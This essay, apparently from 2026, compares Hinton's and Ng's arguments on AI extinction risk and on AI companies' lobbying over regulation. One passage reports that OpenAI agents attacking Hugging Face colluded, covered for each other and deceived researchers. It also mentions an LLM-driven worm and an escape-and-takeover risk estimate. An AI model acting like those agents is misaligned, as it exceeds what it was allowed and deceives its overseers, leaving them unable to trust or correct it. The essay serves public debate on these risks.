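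He gave no number on that occasion. In September, the BBC's Newsnight had asked him about a prediction by Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to ifeng's *AI disaster is getting closer* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Hinton said that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody really knew how to calculate it. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported Hinton's October figure as 10 to 20 percent in the coming decades.

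That is the same range he gave in 2025, when he called it "just gut". His timeline has shortened a lot while his probability has hardly moved, which is a little strange and suggests that the number reflects his level of worry more than the evidence.

### "It could happen"

Ng reported back in his Halloween letter in The Batch, where he complained that the scenarios amounted to "it could happen". In December he asked for a list of the steps to a catastrophe, with a probability for each.

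Ng had looked at one route, bioweapons, in more detail. He told the Senate forum that ChatGPT can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think the same was true of making a bioweapon with AI's help. He also expected drug companies to be producing new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could produce new diseases, which would serve as a warning. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an amateur could use a chatbot to make a bioweapon, but it doesn't address the risk from a system that is itself a better biologist than any human.

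Hinton's favourite reply to people who dismiss the danger doesn't help him against Ng, because Ng disputes the odds it assumes. Hinton said in October 2026 that you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. That is true, but at Ng's odds of 1 in 10 million, everybody would get on. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also objected to Hinton's figure, saying it was "not grounded on science".

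A better answer is that the details should be hard to give if Hinton is right about intelligence. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Asking for a detailed story also creates a problem, because vivid details can mislead people. Ng himself quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how picturing a tsunami makes people overestimate the chance of one. A vivid account of extinction would be more convincing than a vague one but less likely to come true, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. However, the chess analogy assumes that there will be an opponent, which Ng also doubts.

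Ng's own calculation makes it easier to see how much depends on this. Suppose Hinton is right that AI will be far smarter than people, and change Ng's last two figures to match. Give a rogue system a 1 in 2 chance of escaping the other systems and a 1 in 2 chance of gaining the means to kill everyone. With Ng's first figure left alone, the result is

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4,000

which is 2,500 times his original estimate but still far below Hinton's. To reach 10 percent by this route, the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity would have to be 40 percent, since 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. Hinton has other routes in mind as well, such as deliberate misuse, so he isn't committed to that number. But he does need systems to pursue goals that people would hate, and to do so fairly often.

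His best evidence for this came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face. According to Ma, Hinton pointed out that the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they had learned to collaborate and conspired to deceive the human researchers about what they were doing. In October, Hinton said that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened."

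The attack weakens Ng's reason for his first figure. He was relying on AI knowing that people don't want it to break the law, but the agents almost certainly knew this and it didn't stop them. The attack bears less on his second figure, because the agents that covered for each other came from a single company, and Ng was counting on other leading systems to raise the alarm. It has very little bearing on the third, because breaking into a website is far from being able to kill everyone on Earth, and none of the agents was trying to do that.

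## Do AI companies want regulation, as Ng says, or resist it, as Hinton says?

Hinton and Ng argued about company motives again on 5 August 2026, this time in person, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. They shared a keynote stage with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who created ImageNet, an image database central to the AI boom of the 2010s.

According to Buntz, Ng said that leading AI labs were often behind the fearmongering and wanted to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Ng said that companies that had warned of extinction were now lobbying to keep AI closed. He had made much the same complaint in 2023.

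Hinton thinks AI companies resist regulation, as other industries do. "All industries would like not to be regulated," he said, and gave tobacco as his example. He said the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that developing AI is like a car's accelerator and regulation is like the brakes. He thinks regulation is like the steering wheel, because it lets people develop AI in a direction that works for them. He had already used the image in Geneva that April, when he called AI "a very fast car with no steering wheel", according to *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (Okic, 2026).

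Both men distrust the companies, but Ng's view implies that companies that warn about AI would be lobbying for rules, especially rules that hurt open-weight models, while Hinton's implies that they would be lobbying against rules, or at least against any that bind them.

Both men made concessions. Hinton acknowledged that there was room for fearmongering and that financial incentives played a part in AI development, but he said there was still a lot to worry about. He mentioned a computer worm, described in recent University of Toronto research, that uses language models to look for new security flaws instead of trying the same one everywhere. Ng accepted that there were security risks. He said models trained on the public internet can become good at anything from school exams to cyberattacks, but he objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world".

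That concession matters for policy because a model that can attack computers is worth testing before release, whether or not it could take over the world. Hinton's minimum demand was similarly modest. According to WAV Group's *AI Legends*, he wanted the law to make companies test powerful systems before release and give the results to the government. Ng was wary of control by governments as well as by companies. Li thought the choice between open and closed was artificial. In nuclear physics, she said, scientists generally publish their papers openly while governments tightly control uranium. The comparison is good, but a downloadable model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people can copy it as easily as a paper and use it like a material.

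Hinton's own comparison with cigarette makers works less well. They spent decades denying that their product killed people, whereas the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that theirs might. The tobacco industry behaved as Hinton describes for about forty years, but its largest company, Philip Morris, then did what Ng describes and backed the 2009 law that put cigarettes under the US Food and Drug Administration. Its smaller rivals fought the law and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on marketing make it harder to win customers from the market leader.

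### California's SB 1047

In 2024 a California bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, forced AI companies to take a position on specific rules. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but they wouldn't have needed a licence. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

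Hinton backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In a joint letter with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, he called it the bare minimum. Ng and Li opposed it. Ng argued in The Batch that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He didn't think the motor's maker should have to guarantee that nobody would use it in a bomb.

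OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill too. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

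This counts against Ng's account. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement the year before, and their companies then fought a fairly mild law meant to prevent catastrophes. The law's cost threshold spared start-ups. Meta, which competes directly with OpenAI and Google, had the most to fear from the bill as a publisher of open-weight models. If OpenAI and Google had wanted a rule that would hurt open models, they could have kept quiet and let this one pass.

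Ng could reply that the bill would have burdened OpenAI and Google too, and that companies seeking regulation for their own gain wouldn't support a law that harms their own business. That is fair, but it reduces his claim to the idea that companies like rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, which is true of nearly every company and has little to do with extinction.

Ng didn't narrow his claim after the veto of SB 1047. In his letter on the psychology of AI doom in The Batch, he wrote that companies training large models "have pushed governments to place large regulatory burdens on competitors". Some of them may have done so elsewhere, but most of them had opposed the bill.

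### Lobbying after the veto

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described the incentives much as Hinton does. They signed an open letter, which Hinton endorsed, asking for better whistleblower protection. The letter said that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

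OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits that description well. In March it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous, two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched with more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has always been dismissive of talk of extinction, was another main backer. The group says it wants a single national framework, but its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill.

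Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047. SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic also proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

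Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill in July 2026. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the findings, and civil penalties for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version had none of these requirements.

So a company's warnings about extinction are a poor guide to its lobbying. Meta rarely gave such warnings and fought SB 1047, but OpenAI and Google, which had signed the statement, also fought the bill. Among the large developers, only Anthropic combined alarming public warnings with steady support for binding rules. The screening before release that Anthropic requested is close to the licensing that Ng accused companies of wanting in 2023, so his account describes that request fairly well. It explains a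 law like SB 53 less well, because that law spares small competitors from most of its duties.

Amodei answered the accusation in August 2026, writing on X that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He added that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what is in it.

Some critics think Anthropic has asked for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected to Amodei's plan to start with transparency rules and add stricter ones once there was more evidence, because he thought powerful AI was one or two years away and it had taken almost three years from the launch of ChatGPT to get even SB 53. A company might choose this order to look responsible without being constrained, or because it was worried about writing bad rules too early, which is the reason Amodei gave.

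Anthropic was also less keen on government control when it applied to Anthropic's own models. In the summer of 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that forced two of the company's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic may well have been right about the flaw, but its objection fits Hinton's claim that AI companies resist regulation.

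### Open-weight models

Ng's accusation at Ai4 was mainly about open-weight models, where he had better evidence. Two weeks before the panel, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they would gain from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, was among those who said greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture.

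OpenAI's warnings were mostly about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. US officials had accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models cheaply. OpenAI said that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness". That may be sincere, but a crackdown on distillation could still restrict open models, including ones whose developers hadn't copied anything.

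The companies then split over open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, had prompted talk of a ban, and companies responded with an open letter, dated 24 July, urging Washington not to restrict such models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatory companies. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

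When Ng spoke on 5 August, two of the three companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement had just publicly opposed what he said such companies were lobbying for. Signing commits a company to little, and OpenAI signed late. But a company that badly wanted a crackdown on open-weight models would probably not have signed.

Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal in a post on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable ones entirely.

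A rule like this treats open and closed models alike on paper but might disadvantage open ones in practice. Amodei pointed out that it is very hard to put guardrails on an open-weight model or monitor its use, and that nobody can withdraw it after release. If the test measures what a model could do once somebody has removed its safeguards, an open model will fail more often than an equally capable closed one whose developer controls access. That might be good policy, since the difference in risk could be real, but it is also what Ng fears, and Amodei's denial that he wants a ban doesn't fully address that concern. Much depends on the threshold for "sufficiently capable", because the best open models are the ones that compete with Anthropic's.

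### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, the companies that make closed models began asking for limits on their own work. Some of their staff had already acted in late July, when more than 1,100 employees of rival labs signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI. Anthropic joined the statement as a company. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

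*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that by 9 September OpenAI was calling for a slower race. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee, and said Anthropic would do so immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction.

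Hinton took that month's warnings seriously, including the 10 percent figure from Anthropic's departing researcher. He can consistently believe both that companies resist regulation and that the danger some of their people describe is real. But his claim that all industries would prefer not to be regulated doesn't explain why three leading developers would ask to be slowed down.

The companies' public positions fit Ng's account better than Hinton's. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, described OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as calling for outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models were much less keen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the worries "made up". Ng would have predicted roughly this split. But the split would be much the same if everyone were sincere, because people who think powerful models are dangerous are less likely to give them away.

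Anthropic also had something to gain. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant it as reassurance, but readers of Yandle will notice that such an agreement also protects the leader's position.

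This explanation should be used sparingly, though. If Anthropic supports a slowdown because it is ahead, we would expect OpenAI and xAI to oppose one because they are behind. If we can also say they support one because they need time to catch up, then self-interest can explain any position a company takes, so it can't help us predict which position that will be.

The labs' next step fit Hinton's account much better. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to regulate themselves. Industries that want to avoid binding rules usually offer something similar, as American cigarette companies did when they adopted a voluntary advertising code in 1964. The accord is also compatible with Ng's view, since a company might sign it while waiting for the law it wanted, but his view gives no particular reason to expect it.

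Amodei didn't think it was enough, and on 30 November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. A year earlier, Brockman had helped fund a campaign against state AI laws.

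These proposals are hard to fit into either account. A company that was only exploiting the fear of extinction would resist the 60-to-90-day wait, because it limits what the company itself can build. But the power to block a release amounts to licensing, which Ng had predicted. Amodei wrote that companies need "to not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". Industry leaders were now requesting the brakes that Hinton said the industry had invoked to frighten people away from regulation.

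Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He repeated the argument that big labs can absorb compliance costs, and added that such duties don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Ng had also made the point about costs in August, according to an interview summary in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). The objection is sound for a rule that covers every model, but much weaker for one that covers only the most capable. Businesses that customise a very capable open-weight model fall between these cases, and Ng has most reason to worry about them.

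Calling for limits is also easier than delaying work. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is a significant delay in a race this close, though not a ruinous one. OpenAI and Google have yet to face a bill that contains the limits their leaders endorsed in November. When California proposed milder limits in 2024, both companies asked the governor's office to reject them.
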